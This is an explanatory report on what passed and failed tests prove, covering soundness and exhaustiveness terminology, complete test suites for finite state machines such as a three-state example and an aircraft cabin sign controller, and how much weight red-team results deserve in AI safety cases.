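# What passed and failed tests prove: one-sided test guarantees and red-team evidence in AI safety cases

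## What can a passed test and a failed test each prove?

A one-sided test guarantee applies to only one of a test's two possible verdicts, pass or fail. With some collections of tests, a pass proves that the system meets a safety requirement, but a failure proves nothing about that requirement. With others, a failure proves that the system breaks the requirement, but a pass does not prove that it meets it. Computer scientists developed much of the theory for communication protocols and for embedded controllers such as those in trains, where a model small enough to analyse can describe the intended behaviour completely. The distinction also matters for AI models, because developers test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour and then have to argue from the results that a model is safe enough to use.

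### The parts of a test

Every test has four parts: an input, the system under test, the output and the oracle (Mughal and Bilal, 2026, *LLM-Based Test Oracles*). The system under test is the implementation that the tester runs. Unless stated otherwise, the tester observes only its inputs and outputs. The oracle is the rule, program or person that decides whether an output passes or fails. A test suite is a set of tests, and a system passes the suite if it passes every test in it. The requirement is the property that the tester wants to establish. It needs its own name because a suite can easily check more or less than the requirement demands.

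Krafczyk and Peleska's *Exhaustive Property Oriented Model-based Testing With Symbolic Finite State Machines* models a small device that reads a temperature sensor and outputs "OK", "warning" or "alarm". A simpler, hypothetical version for a boiler takes whole-number readings from 0 to 110 degrees. It should output "OK" below 100, "warning" at exactly 100 and "alarm" above 100. The safety requirement is only that the device output "alarm" at every reading above 100, because a missing warning at 100 would not hurt anyone. We assume for now that the device responds only to the current reading, and always in the same way.

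One test of this device feeds in 105, and the oracle checks that the output is "alarm". This oracle is easy to build because the design states the right answer. Mughal and Bilal write that for most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem. Large language models now write oracles or act as oracles themselves. In just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle reached its verdict without a specification of what the program should do, so someone who disputes the verdict has little to check it against.

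### Two claims, four combinations

Two separate claims can link a verdict to the requirement. The pass claim is "if the system passes the suite, it meets the requirement". The failure claim is "if the system fails the suite, it violates the requirement".

Each claim is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, which negates both halves and swaps them. The contrapositive of the pass claim is "every system that violates the requirement fails the suite", so a tester defending that claim must show that the suite catches every possible violator, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The contrapositive of the failure claim is "every system that meets the requirement passes the suite", so a tester defending it only has to show that the suite never rejects such a system.

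Neither claim implies the other, and each is trivial to satisfy alone. A suite that fails every system satisfies the pass claim, because no violator ever passes, and a suite that passes every system satisfies the failure claim. Useful suites differ in which claims they support, and the boiler alarm is simple enough to show all four combinations.

| | A failure proves a violation | A failure may have another cause |
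|---|---|---|
| A pass proves the requirement | Feed in every reading from 101 to 110. Fail the device only if an alarm is missing. | Feed in every reading from 0 to 110. Fail the device on any departure from the design. |
| A pass leaves the requirement open | Feed in 105. Fail the device only if the alarm is missing. | Feed in 100 and 105. Fail the device on any departure from the design. |

A device that outputs "OK" instead of "warning" at 100 fails both suites in the right-hand column, even though it sounds the alarm whenever it must. A device that stays silent at 103 is dangerous, but it passes both suites in the bottom row if it otherwise follows the design.

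A suite's place in the table depends on the requirement. If the requirement becomes "the device follows its design exactly", the suite that runs from 0 to 110 moves to the top left, because every failure now counts as a violation. Under the narrower requirement, the top-left suite is the better choice for this toy device because it needs only ten tests, while the top-right suite needs 111. For machines with internal states, top-left suites usually need more tests than top-right ones, so *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2021) recommends top-right suites for practical use.

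Everything in the top row also depends on the assumption that the device has no memory. The alarm that Krafczyk and Peleska describe does have memory, because once it sounds, it keeps sounding until the reading drops a set distance below the threshold. A faulty device with memory might respond correctly to 103 at first but stay silent at 103 after an earlier alarm. A test suite that tries each reading once could miss this fault. A pass therefore proves the requirement only for a stated set of possible implementations, which testing theorists call the fault domain.

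The oracle has to be right as well. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives the example of an oracle that expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, in an application where that accuracy is adequate. A failure reported by such an oracle doesn't prove that the program is wrong. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs can miss faults in the rest, so a pass doesn't prove that the program handled the test input correctly. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written by AI, describes a subtler case. A test of memory pointers kept passing on a broken multiplication instruction because the test used the same wrong index formula to write its arrays and to read them back, so the errors cancelled. The AI agent doing the programming had no reason to doubt the pass.

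### Dijkstra's remark and its reversal

The best-known sentence about what tests prove describes the bottom-left cell. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about hardware. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed every product to be right. Testers could only try a sample, which might miss whole classes of critical cases.

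Dijkstra held that one cannot convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct as long as one treats it as a black box, a condition that the famous sentence leaves out. He concluded that one should look inside the mechanism and use its structure. Knowledge about the system can also allow tests to demonstrate correctness. In the boiler example, ten tests are enough because the critical readings are few and the device is assumed to have no memory. *Toward a theory of test data selection* gives a general theorem that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. The theorem helps in practice only where a tester can show that a given test is reliable.

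Testing theorists call a suite exhaustive if every system that violates the requirement fails it. (Dijkstra used "exhaustive testing" to mean trying every input.) An exhaustive suite that sometimes fails good systems belongs in the top-right cell. It reverses Dijkstra's asymmetry, because a pass shows that the system meets the requirement but a failure does not show that the system violates it. If the boiler alarm fails the suite that runs from 0 to 110, it still departs from its design somewhere. Most programmers would call that a bug, though it may not endanger anybody.

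### The two meanings of "sound"

Two neighbouring fields use the word "sound" for opposite claims. *Testing Concurrent Systems* (Tretmans, 1999) sets out the standard definitions in testing theory. A suite is sound if every correct implementation passes it, exhaustive if every incorrect implementation fails it, and complete if it is both. Failing a sound suite therefore proves that an implementation is incorrect, while passing an exhaustive one proves that it is correct. Tretmans observes that complete suites are usually infinite, so testers normally ask only for soundness. This puts most everyday testing in Dijkstra's cell, where a failed test proves a fault but a passed test does not prove correctness.

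Researchers who verify programs and neural networks use "sound" to mean that a pass can be trusted. A verifier is an algorithm that tries to prove a property of a system, typically by analysing its structure. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds.

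*FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes how a verifier can be sound without being complete. The verifier computes bounds that are certain to enclose every value the network can produce. Suppose the requirement is that an output stays below 6. If the computed bounds are 1 and 5.5, the requirement holds. If the bounds are 0 and 7, they are too loose to prove the requirement, even if the network's real outputs always stay between 2 and 5.

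If "unknown" counts as a failure to pass, this verifier gives the same guarantee as a test suite in the top-right cell. A verification researcher would call the verifier sound but incomplete, while a testing theorist would call a suite with that guarantee exhaustive but not sound.

| Guarantee | Term for a test suite | Term for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Every system that passes meets the requirement | exhaustive | sound |
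| Every system that meets the requirement passes | sound | complete |
| Both | complete | sound and complete |

The clash arises because people take different tools to be claiming different things. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis defines an analysis as sound if whatever it claims is true, and notes that the claim is often only assumed by the user. People read a bug detector's output as "these bugs are real", so a sound detector raises no false alarms. They read a verifier's output as "there are no bugs", so a sound verifier misses none, which makes it a complete bug finder. Testing theory treats a suite as a bug detector, so a sound suite is one that raises no false alarms.

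Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* shows the same reversal with a tool that looks for dead code, meaning code that can never run. Suppose the tool wrongly marks some live code as dead. If the tool is a style checker, the programmer gets a false alarm, and the tool is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes dead code, the compiler removes code the program needs, and the tool is unsound.

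Usage varies even within testing research. Staats and colleagues apply the verification terms to oracles. In *Exhaustive test sets for algebraic specifications*, Aiguier, Arnould and colleagues call a suite "unbiased" if it never rejects a correct system and "valid" if it rejects every incorrect one. They call a suite that does both "exhaustive", while Tretmans would call it "complete". From here on, this report uses the testing terms in the table for suites and the verification terms for verifiers.

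### Evidence that proves neither claim

Most evidence about AI models supports neither claim with certainty. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system behave harmfully. For instance, testers might try to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon. If they find no harmful behavior, that does not prove there was none to find. Szász and colleagues make the equivalent point about automated attacks on neural networks. A program that searches for an input on which the network errs, and returns "true" when it finds none, is a complete verifier but not a sound one. A successful attack proves a violation only if the oracle has judged the output correctly and the requirement forbids even one such output.

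Developers can present such results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case for the boiler alarm might claim that the alarm protects the staff of a particular boiler room. The evidence would be the test record and reasons to believe that the alarm has no memory. If a result falls short of proof, whoever writes the case has to explain how much weight it deserves.

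The likelihood ratio is a measure of that weight. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that a model is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4. The red team reports harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe models. It also reports harmful behaviour in 30% of acceptable models, either because it finds a rare, tolerable lapse or because the oracle misclassifies an output. A report of harmful behaviour therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A null result, meaning a campaign with no observed failures, has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7, which lowers the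 odds to 1 to 28, a probability of about 3%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are unsafe, and the red team catches 180 of them and misses 20. Of the 800 acceptable models, 240 fail because of false alarms and 560 pass. So 180 of the 420 models that fail are unsafe, and so are 20 of the 580 that pass.

If "unsafe" means "violates the requirement", the pass claim and the failure claim give this ratio its extreme values. Under the pass claim, an unsafe system never passes, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of zero and reduces the odds that the system is unsafe to zero, whatever they were before. Under the failure claim, an acceptable system never fails, so a failure has an infinite ratio. If a suite is exhaustive but not sound, a pass still has a ratio of zero, but the ratio for a failure is finite. Since every unsafe system fails the suite, that ratio is 1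 divided by the share of acceptable systems that also fail. If half of them do, a failure only doubles the odds that the system is unsafe.

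## How can a finite test suite certify a safety requirement?

Ten tests were enough for the boiler alarm only because it had no memory. If a controller has memory, its response to an input can depend on any number of earlier inputs, so a requirement on it covers infinitely many input sequences. Huang and Peleska showed how a finite suite can still prove the requirement. The tester needs an upper limit on the number of internal states in the implementation and a reference model, which is a state machine that describes the full intended behaviour.

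Their 2021 strategy extends their *Safety-Complete Test Suites* (2017), which presented suites that, under similar assumptions, reveal every safety violation but may miss errors that don't affect safety. The 2017 method could only grade outputs by how critical they were. The 2021 strategy ties each requirement to a state and an input, so the same output can be harmless in one situation and forbidden in another.

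### State machines and requirements

A finite state machine has a finite number of states, inputs and outputs, and a fixed initial state. It is deterministic if each state and input allow at most one reaction (an output and a next state), and completely specified if they always allow at least one. Huang and Peleska assume both properties, so each input sequence produces exactly one output sequence. They also assume that the reference model, M, is minimal, meaning that for any two of its n states, some input sequence produces different outputs depending on which of the two the machine starts in. Otherwise, one could merge the two states without changing the machine's behaviour.

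Their running example has three states, the inputs a and b, and the outputs 0, 1 and 2. It starts in q0.

| State of M | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | output 1, go to q2 | output 2, go to q1 |
| q1 | output 0, stay in q1 | output 0, go to q0 |
| q2 | output 0, stay in q2 | output 2, go to q1 |

For example, the input sequence aab takes M to q2, keeps it there and then takes it to q1, producing the outputs 1, 0 and 2.

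An elementary requirement R(q, x, Z) consists of a state q of the model, an input x and a set Z of allowed outputs. An implementation meets the requirement if it responds to x with an output in Z after every input sequence that takes the model to q. The requirement uses the model's state because the tester cannot see the implementation's states but can work out which state the model would reach after the same inputs. Z must contain the model's output for x in state q. It must also leave out at least one possible output, since otherwise no implementation could violate the requirement.

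Outputs in Z that differ from the model's own are called acceptable deviations. Huang and Peleska illustrate them with a speed monitor that should apply the service brakes when a train goes too fast. If it triggers the emergency brakes instead, the train slows down more effectively and the only drawback is a less comfortable ride, so Z can include both kinds of braking. Releasing the brakes would be dangerous, so Z must exclude it.

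A composite requirement joins several elementary requirements, and an implementation has to meet all of them. The composite requirement in the three-state example has three parts:

- R(q0, a, {0, 1})
- R(q1, b, {0, 2})
- R(q2, a, {0, 1})

It places no restriction on the other three combinations of state and input.

The strictest composite requirement covers every state and every input and allows only the model's own output each time. Huang and Peleska prove that satisfying it amounts to I/O equivalence, meaning the implementation and the model give the same outputs for every input sequence. If the two differ, then on the shortest input sequence that shows a difference, all the outputs before the last one agree. The last output is therefore wrong for the state the model had reached, which violates one of the elementary requirements.

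An I/O-equivalent implementation therefore meets every requirement of this kind. Testers already had methods for building test suites that prove I/O equivalence, and they could use those suites to certify any single requirement. The new strategy is therefore useful only if it needs fewer tests than those suites.

### An implementation that deviates harmlessly

Huang and Peleska's example includes an implementation, S, whose states we call s0, s1 and s2. S behaves exactly like M except that input a in s2 leads back to s0, whereas M stays in q2. We can check whether S meets the requirement by running both machines side by side on the same inputs and listing each pair of states they reach together. There are at most nine pairs, so the list must end, and here it has only four.

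| State of M | State of S | Restricted input | Allowed outputs | Output of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | s0 | a | 0, 1 | 1 |
| q1 | s1 | b | 0, 2 | 0 |
| q2 | s2 | a | 0, 1 | 0 |
| q2 | s0 | a | 0, 1 | 1 |

M and S differ only in the bottom row, which they first reach after the inputs aa. A third a makes M output 0 and S output 1, so S is not I/O equivalent to M. S still meets the requirement because all its outputs are allowed.

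This check used the transition table of S, which a tester with black-box access does not have. The test suite has to establish the same fact from outputs alone.

### Choosing the tests

The construction starts by removing from the model whatever is irrelevant to the requirement. Huang and Peleska build a second machine, M1, with the same states and moves between them but different outputs. They replace the output with the whole set Z where an elementary requirement R(q, x, Z) applies, and with the symbol "any output" everywhere else.

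Some states that differ in M become equivalent in M1. In the example, in both q0 and q2, input a now has the output {0, 1} and leads to q2, while input b has "any output" and leads to q1. No input sequence can separate q0 from q2 in M1, so a tester checking the requirement has no reason to separate them. State q1 remains distinct because there the requirement restricts the output for b but not for a.

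The construction also needs a state cover and distinguishing sequences. A state cover, V, is a set of input sequences that together take the model to each of its states. It must include the empty sequence, which leaves the model in its initial state. In the example, V can consist of the empty sequence, which leads to q0, a, which leads to q2, and b, which leads to q1. A distinguishing sequence for two states is an input sequence that produces different outputs from them. Input b distinguishes q1 from q2, because M outputs 0 from q1 and 2 from q2. It doesn't distinguish q0 from q2, because M outputs 2 and moves to q1 from either state. Any sequence that distinguishes them must therefore begin with a.

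Let m ≥ n be the upper limit on the number of states in the implementation. Theorem 2 of the paper sets two conditions for the suite.

**Coverage.** The suite contains every sequence in V, followed by every possible sequence of up to m − n + 1 further inputs.

**Separation.** For each pair of these sequences listed in the table, the suite contains both members, each followed by the same distinguishing sequence. An "extended sequence" is a member of V followed by 1 to m − n + 1 further inputs.

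| Pair of sequences | Separation required if they lead to |
|---|---|
| two members of V | different states of M |
| a member of V and an extended sequence | states that differ in M1 |
| two extended sequences, one of which is the beginning of the other | states that differ in M1 |

If an implementation has at most m states and gives exactly the model's outputs on a suite that satisfies both conditions, it meets the requirement.

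The number m − n + 1 comes from counting the inputs needed after V to try every transition. The members of V lead the model to n different states, and the separation tests show that they lead a passing implementation to n different states too, so at most m − n of the implementation's states remain unvisited. Each additional input allowed after V brings at least one new state within reach until none are left, so V followed by up to m − n inputs reaches every state. One more input tries every transition. This reveals each transition's output but not the state it leads to, so the suite also needs separation tests.

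In the example, suppose the implementation has no more states than the model, so m = n = 3. Coverage then requires following each member of V with up to one more input, which gives the sequences aa, ab, ba and bb and their beginnings. Separation adds a third input to each of these four sequences. For instance, the empty sequence and ab lead to q0 and q1, which differ in M1. Input b distinguishes them, so the suite needs b and abb. A tester sees an output after every input, so a longer test also covers all its beginnings. Huang and Peleska give the complete suite as four tests, aab, abb, bab and bba.

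A suite for I/O equivalence needs one more test, aaa. The empty sequence and aa lead to q0 and q2, which differ in M but not in M1, so the tester has to separate them with a sequence that begins with a. Huang and Peleska generated the equivalence suite with the H-method, a standard technique that Dorofeeva, El-Fakih and Yevtushenko published in 2005, and obtained the same four tests plus aaa. The implementation S passes those four tests but fails aaa.

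The proof depends on a strict oracle, which compares each output with the model's own output rather than with the set of outputs that the requirement allows. An implementation can therefore fail because of a deviation that the requirement permits.

### Why a pass is a proof

The proof assumes that an implementation passes the suite but violates the requirement, and derives a contradiction. Its main idea is that a long violation can always be shortened enough for the suite to have caught it.

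Suppose the implementation violates R(q, x, Z). Then there is an input sequence that takes the model to q, after which the implementation responds to x with a forbidden output. Since V contains the empty sequence, any such sequence consists of a member of V followed by a remainder. Consider all the violating sequences that lead the model to q or to a state equivalent to q in M1. The same set Z applies to x in all these states. Among these sequences, choose vτ, with v in V and the remainder τ as short as possible.

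The remainder must contain at least m − n + 1 inputs. If it were shorter, the suite would have included vτ followed by x under the coverage condition, and the implementation would have failed by producing the forbidden output.

The n members of V, together with the sequences that consist of v followed by the first 1, 2, …, m − n + 1 inputs of τ, make m + 1 sequences. They are all different, because if one of the added sequences were a member of V, the violation could start from that member and would have a shorter remainder. Since the implementation has at most m states, at least two of the m + 1 sequences, α and β, must take it to the same state.

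The separation tests limit what α and β can be. Suppose they took the model to states that differ in M1. The suite would then contain both α and β followed by the same distinguishing sequence, and the model would produce different outputs for that sequence in the two tests. The implementation starts the sequence from the same state both times, so it can produce only one series of outputs and would fail at least one of these tests. The same argument shows that α and β can't both be members of V. So α and β lead to states that are equivalent in M1, and at least one of them, say β, is a beginning of vτ that extends past v. The other, α, is either a member of V or a shorter beginning of vτ.

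Finally, we replace β with α at the start of vτ and keep the rest of the sequence. The implementation passes through the same states from there on, so it still ends with the forbidden output. The model ends in a state equivalent in M1 to the one it reached before, so that output is still forbidden. The new violating sequence has a shorter remainder than vτ, which contradicts vτ having the shortest one possible and proves the theorem.

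The three-state example is small enough to confirm the result without the theorem. A transition table for three states and two inputs has six entries. Each entry can combine any of three outputs with any of three next states, so there are 9<sup>6</sup> = 531,441 possible tables. Suppose a machine with at most three states passes the four tests. Its outputs then show that the empty sequence, a and b lead to three different states:

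- in the initial state, a gives 1 and b gives 2
- in the state after a, a gives 0 and b gives 2
- in the state after b, both inputs give 0

The machine has no other states, so each two-input sequence must lead to one of these three. After ab and after ba, input b gives 0, so both sequences lead to the state after b. After bb, input a gives 1, so the machine is back in its initial state. After aa, input b gives 2, which rules out only the state after b. If aa leads to the state after a, the machine is M. If it leads to the initial state, the machine is S. Apart from the names of the states, these are the only two machines with at most three states that pass, and both meet the requirement.

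A machine with four states can pass the same four tests and still violate the requirement, so the guarantee holds only if the limit on the number of states is correct.

### The aircraft cabin signs

To see how many tests the strategy saves, Huang and Peleska applied it to a slightly simplified version of a real aircraft cabin controller. The controller operates the "fasten seat belt" signs above the seats and the "return to seat" signs in the lavatories. It has nine inputs:

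- the cockpit switch moves to off, on or automatic
- the cabin loses pressure or regains it
- the altitude becomes excessive or returns to the permitted range
- an "automatic condition", which may depend on the landing gear, flaps and oil pressure, becomes true or false

The model has 24 states, one for each combination of the three switch positions and the three yes-or-no conditions. In normal flight, the switch turns both signs on or off, except in its automatic position, where the automatic condition controls them. If the cabin loses pressure or the altitude is too high, the seat belt signs must be on and the "return to seat" signs off, because passengers in the lavatories should stay there.

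Huang and Peleska tested two composite requirements. Under R1, whenever the cabin loses pressure, the seat belt signs must go on and the "return to seat" signs must go off. R2 extends this to excessive altitude and requires the signs to stay that way until both dangers have passed. It also requires that in normal flight, moving the switch to "on" turns on both signs.

R1 expands into 24 elementary requirements, one for each state, and R2 expands into 168. The model has 24 × 9 = 216 combinations of state and input, so R1 restricts a ninth of them and R2 restricts more than three quarters.

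The table gives the number of tests in each suite, with the time in seconds that a desktop computer took to generate it.

| Extra states allowed (m − n) | I/O equivalence | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 518 (1.3 s) | 193 (0.02 s) | 337 (0.03 s) |
| 1 | 4,069 (76.7 s) | 1,737 (0.09 s) | 3,035 (0.2 s) |
| 2 | 35,325 (7,765.6 s) | 15,633 (0.9 s) | 27,327 (2.3 s) |

With no extra states, the suites for R1 and R2 are 63% and 35% smaller than the equivalence suite. With two extra states, the reductions fall to 56% and 23%. The smaller reduction for R2 makes sense, since R2 leaves far fewer outputs unrestricted. Neither requirement allows any acceptable deviations, so all the reductions come from replacing irrelevant outputs with "any output". The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much further the suites could shrink if the tester also tolerated harmless substitutes, such as the emergency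 brakes on the train.

Allowing for extra states increases the number of tests much more than the choice of requirement can reduce it. Each extra state makes the R1 suite exactly nine times as large, and the R2 suite almost exactly nine times as large. This is because the coverage condition requires one more input at the end of each sequence for each extra state, and there are nine inputs to try. Certifying only R1 while allowing for one extra state takes over three times as many tests as proving full I/O equivalence while allowing for none.

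Huang and Peleska give a general upper limit of n<sup>2</sup> × k<sup>m − n + 1</sup> tests, where k is the number of inputs. For the cabin signs with no extra states, the limit is 5,184 tests, about ten times the size of the actual equivalence suite. No test needs more than n + m − 1 inputs.

The generation times differ far more than the suite sizes. With two extra states, the equivalence suite took over two hours to generate and the R1 suite less than a second, although the R1 suite has almost half as many tests. Huang and Peleska do not explain the gap, and part of it may come from the software rather than the method. The number of tests may matter more than the generation time when engineers test hardware and software together, because those tests run in physical time and faster processors do not shorten them.

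One entry in the published transition table looks like a misprint. If the altitude becomes excessive while the switch is on and the cabin has lost pressure, the table leads to a state in which the switch is in the automatic position. After both dangers have passed, the signs would be off even though the pilot had left the switch on. A correct controller would still meet R1 and R2, but it would fail an equivalence suite generated from this table.

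Huang and Peleska suggest using the R1 suite after a change to the code that handles a loss of pressure. They recommend the R2 suite for a newly developed controller if there is no time for the full equivalence suite. Testers could then test the automatic function less thoroughly, because pilots can still switch the signs on by hand if it fails.

The experiment only counts tests, and it covers one controller and two requirements. The guarantee rests on the theorem. *Verified Complete Test Strategies for Finite State Machines* (Sachtleben, 2025) provides verified, executable versions of several strategies for proving I/O equivalence, including the H-method, which the requirement suites build on. Huang and Peleska published their software and model files, so the requirement suites can also be reproduced, although the user has to write M1 by hand.

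### When the inputs are numbers

The cabin controller has nine possible inputs, but many controllers read speeds, temperatures or pressures. If a sensor can report any whole number, no finite suite can try every input. Symbolic finite state machines handle this by giving each transition a condition, such as "the reading is above 100", and a formula for the output. Krafczyk and Peleska extended exhaustive testing of single properties to such machines. Huang, Krafczyk and Peleska (2022) combined this property testing with testing for I/O equivalence in a single theory.

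Most recently, Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, developed a method for choosing a small set of representative inputs for proving I/O equivalence. The tester must know a finite list of conditions and a finite list of output formulas that are enough to describe the implementation. Whenever two conditions can hold at once, at least one representative input must satisfy both. If two output formulas can give different results where those conditions overlap, at least one representative input in the overlap must show the difference.

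Their example has six conditions and five output formulas, and it accepts any whole number as input. Four representative inputs are enough: −11, −2, 7 and 14. In one state, the model outputs the input unchanged if it is even and adds one if it is odd. A faulty implementation instead distinguishes between positive and non-positive inputs. The input 7 takes both the model and the implementation to this state. The input 14 then exposes the fault, because the model outputs 14 and the implementation outputs 15.

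Representatives can stand in for all other inputs because every reading has a representative that satisfies the same conditions in both the model and the implementation. Suppose the two machines give different outputs somewhere along a sequence of readings. If the tester replaces each reading with such a representative, both machines follow the same transitions as before. Where their output formulas disagreed on the original reading, the tester can pick a representative on which they also disagree. So if the machines agree on every sequence of representatives, they agree on every sequence of readings. This reduces the problem to testing an ordinary finite state machine with four inputs, for which complete finite suites already exist.

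The same method can produce a reference model where none exists. A learning algorithm builds a candidate model from the system's observed behaviour, and a complete test suite then compares the model with the system. The algorithm uses each failed test to correct the model. Once the system passes the whole suite, the model is I/O equivalent to it, so requirements that a program called a model checker proves about the model also hold for the system. The conditions and output formulas come from analysing the source code, so this is not purely black-box testing.

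Both uses still require a deterministic system, a limit on the number of its states and a reliable way to reset it before each test. Huang and Peleska have not yet evaluated the new method experimentally, and they leave open how to choose representatives for a particular requirement.

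## Why does a failed run leave the requirement undecided?

The requirement suites in the previous section use a strict oracle, which fails a system for any output that differs from the reference model's. A failure therefore proves only that the system's output differs from the model's, and the requirement may permit that difference.

### Three faults, three failures

The three-state model M and its four tests, aab, abb, bab and bba, illustrate the problem. The requirement allows only the outputs 0 and 1 for input a in states q0 and q2, and only the outputs 0 and 2 for input b in state q1. It restricts nothing else.

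Three faulty copies of M have the same states and moves as M, but each gives one wrong output. The table lists their outputs on the four tests, with those that differ from M's in bold.

| Fault | aab | abb | bab | bba | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (M itself) | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | met |
| b in q0 gives 1 instead of 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | **1**, 0, 0 | **1**, 0, 1 | met |
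| a in q0 gives 0 instead of 1 | **0**, 0, 2 | **0**, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, **0** | met |
| b in q1 gives 1 instead of 0 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, **1** | 2, 0, **1** | 2, **1**, 1 | violated |

All three copies fail the suite, but only the one with the fault in q1 breaks the requirement. The wrong output for b in q0 is irrelevant because the requirement allows any output there. The 0 for a in q0 is an acceptable deviation. Counting failed tests does not identify the violation either, since the acceptable deviation and the violation each fail three tests.

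### Reading a failing trace

A tester with black-box access cannot see which fault a system has, but can learn more from the trace (the inputs and outputs of a test) than from the verdict alone. At each step, the tester runs the earlier inputs through the reference model to find the state the model would be in. If the requirement limits the outputs allowed for the next input in that state, the tester checks whether the observed output is one of them.

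Take the test bba and the copy with the fault in q1, which outputs 2, 1 and 1.

| Step | Model's state | Input | Output | Allowed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q0 | b | 2 | any |
| 2 | q1 | b | 1 | 0, 2 |
| 3 | q0 | a | 1 | 0, 1 |

The output in step 2 is forbidden, so the system violates the requirement. The requirement covers every input sequence that leads the model to q1, and the tester has found one after which the system responds to b with 1. This conclusion does not depend on the limit on the number of states, which matters only for the guarantee that a pass gives.

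The tester should read each trace to the end, because a harmless deviation can come before a forbidden one. For example, a system with both faults in the responses to b outputs 1, 1, 1 on the input bba. The first 1 is irrelevant to the requirement, but the second violates it.

A failed run doesn't show that the system meets the requirement, even if no trace contains a forbidden output. The theorem's proof assumes that the system matched the model on every test, so it no longer applies once a single output differs. The system may still violate the requirement after a sequence that isn't in the suite.

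### Why the same tests need a strict oracle

Huang and Peleska give a counterexample to the obvious remedy of building this reading into the oracle. Under that remedy, the tester would run the same four tests but fail the system only for forbidden outputs. The three-state machine below produces all the outputs they report for the counterexample.

| State | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| t0 (initial) | output 1, stay in t0 | output 1, go to t1 |
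| t1 | output 1, go to t2 | output 0, go to t0 |
| t2 | output 0, go to t0 | output 0, go to t0 |

This machine outputs 1, 1, 1 on aab; 1, 1, 0 on both abb and bab; and 1, 0, 1 on bba. It fails all four tests under the strict oracle but passes them all under the relaxed oracle, because none of these outputs is forbidden. However, the suite misses a violation that the sequence baab reveals. After baa, the model is in q1 and the machine is back in t0, where it responds to b with 1, but the requirement allows only 0 or 2 at that point.

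If input a in t2 led back to t2 instead of t0, the machine would meet the requirement, because whenever the model was in q1, the machine would be in t1 or t2 and would respond to b with 0. None of the four tests uses this move, so the original and changed machines produce the same outputs on the suite. A tester who sees those outputs cannot tell whether the system meets the requirement, even knowing that it has at most three states.

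The step of the proof that uses the separation tests fails under the relaxed oracle. Under the strict oracle, these tests show that the empty sequence, a and b lead a passing system to three different states, the most it can have. The relaxed oracle lets the counterexample pass even though the empty sequence and a both leave it in t0. Its third state, t2, is one input further away than the proof assumes, and the suite ends before trying every move from t2.

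Choosing different separating sequences would not help. The output 0 is acceptable everywhere, so a one-state machine that always outputs 0 meets the requirement. An oracle that must pass this machine can't reject a system for not showing three different states.

### A suite with two conclusive verdicts

Huang and Peleska's second strategy produces complete test suites for the requirement. They first turn the requirement into a machine, M1′, that can do everything the requirement permits. M1′ has the same states and moves as M. Where the requirement restricts the output, M1′ can give any output in the allowed set, and elsewhere it can give any output. M1′ is nondeterministic because the same input in the same state can produce different outputs, but it always leads to the same next state.

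The language of a machine is the set of all input-output sequences it can produce. Huang and Peleska prove that a system meets the requirement if and only if M1′ can produce every sequence in the system's language. If M1′ can produce them all, the system never gives a forbidden output, because M1′ never does. For the converse, suppose the system can produce some sequence that M1′ cannot, and take the shortest one. M1′ can produce every step except the last, so it cannot give the last output in that situation. But M1′ can give any output where the requirement doesn't restrict the output. So the last step must combine a restricted input with a forbidden output, which violates the requirement.

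Testing for language inclusion, also called reduction testing, can require long input sequences. Peleska and Huang (2021) prove in their lecture notes *Test Automation* that trying every input sequence of length mn is enough if the model has n states and the system has at most m. They consider the model and the system running side by side. There are at most mn pairs of states, so every reachable pair can be reached within mn − 1 inputs. One more input then reveals any wrong output that is possible from that pair.

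Their example shows that shorter tests are not always enough. Only one input is possible, so a test can only repeat it. The model has three states and allows the outputs 0 and 1, except on every third input, when it allows only 0. The system has four states and can output 1 only on every fourth input. They first conflict at input 12, where the system can output 1 but the model allows only 0, so no test of 11 or fewer inputs can reveal the conflict.

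A strict oracle can fail a system long before the system violates the requirement. Suppose the reference model repeats the outputs 1, 1, 0, the requirement restricts only every third output, and the system repeats 0, 0, 0, 1. The strict oracle fails this system on the first input, but that failure shows only that the system differs from the model. The system doesn't violate the requirement until input 12.

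Methods based on state counting usually need far fewer tests than trying every sequence. Huang and Peleska applied one of these methods to their example, and it produced 39 tests. States q0 and q2 are interchangeable in M1′, so a minimal version has two states. If the system has at most three states, a test may need up to 2 × 3 = 6 inputs.

Huang and Peleska used a further theorem to shorten this suite. Only a step that the requirement restricts can fail, so a tester can cut each test after its last restricted step. After removing duplicates and tests that were the beginnings of others, they had 16 tests left.

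| Suite | Tests | Inputs in the longest test | A pass proves | A failure proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exhaustive, for the requirement | 4 | 3 | the requirement | a departure from the model |
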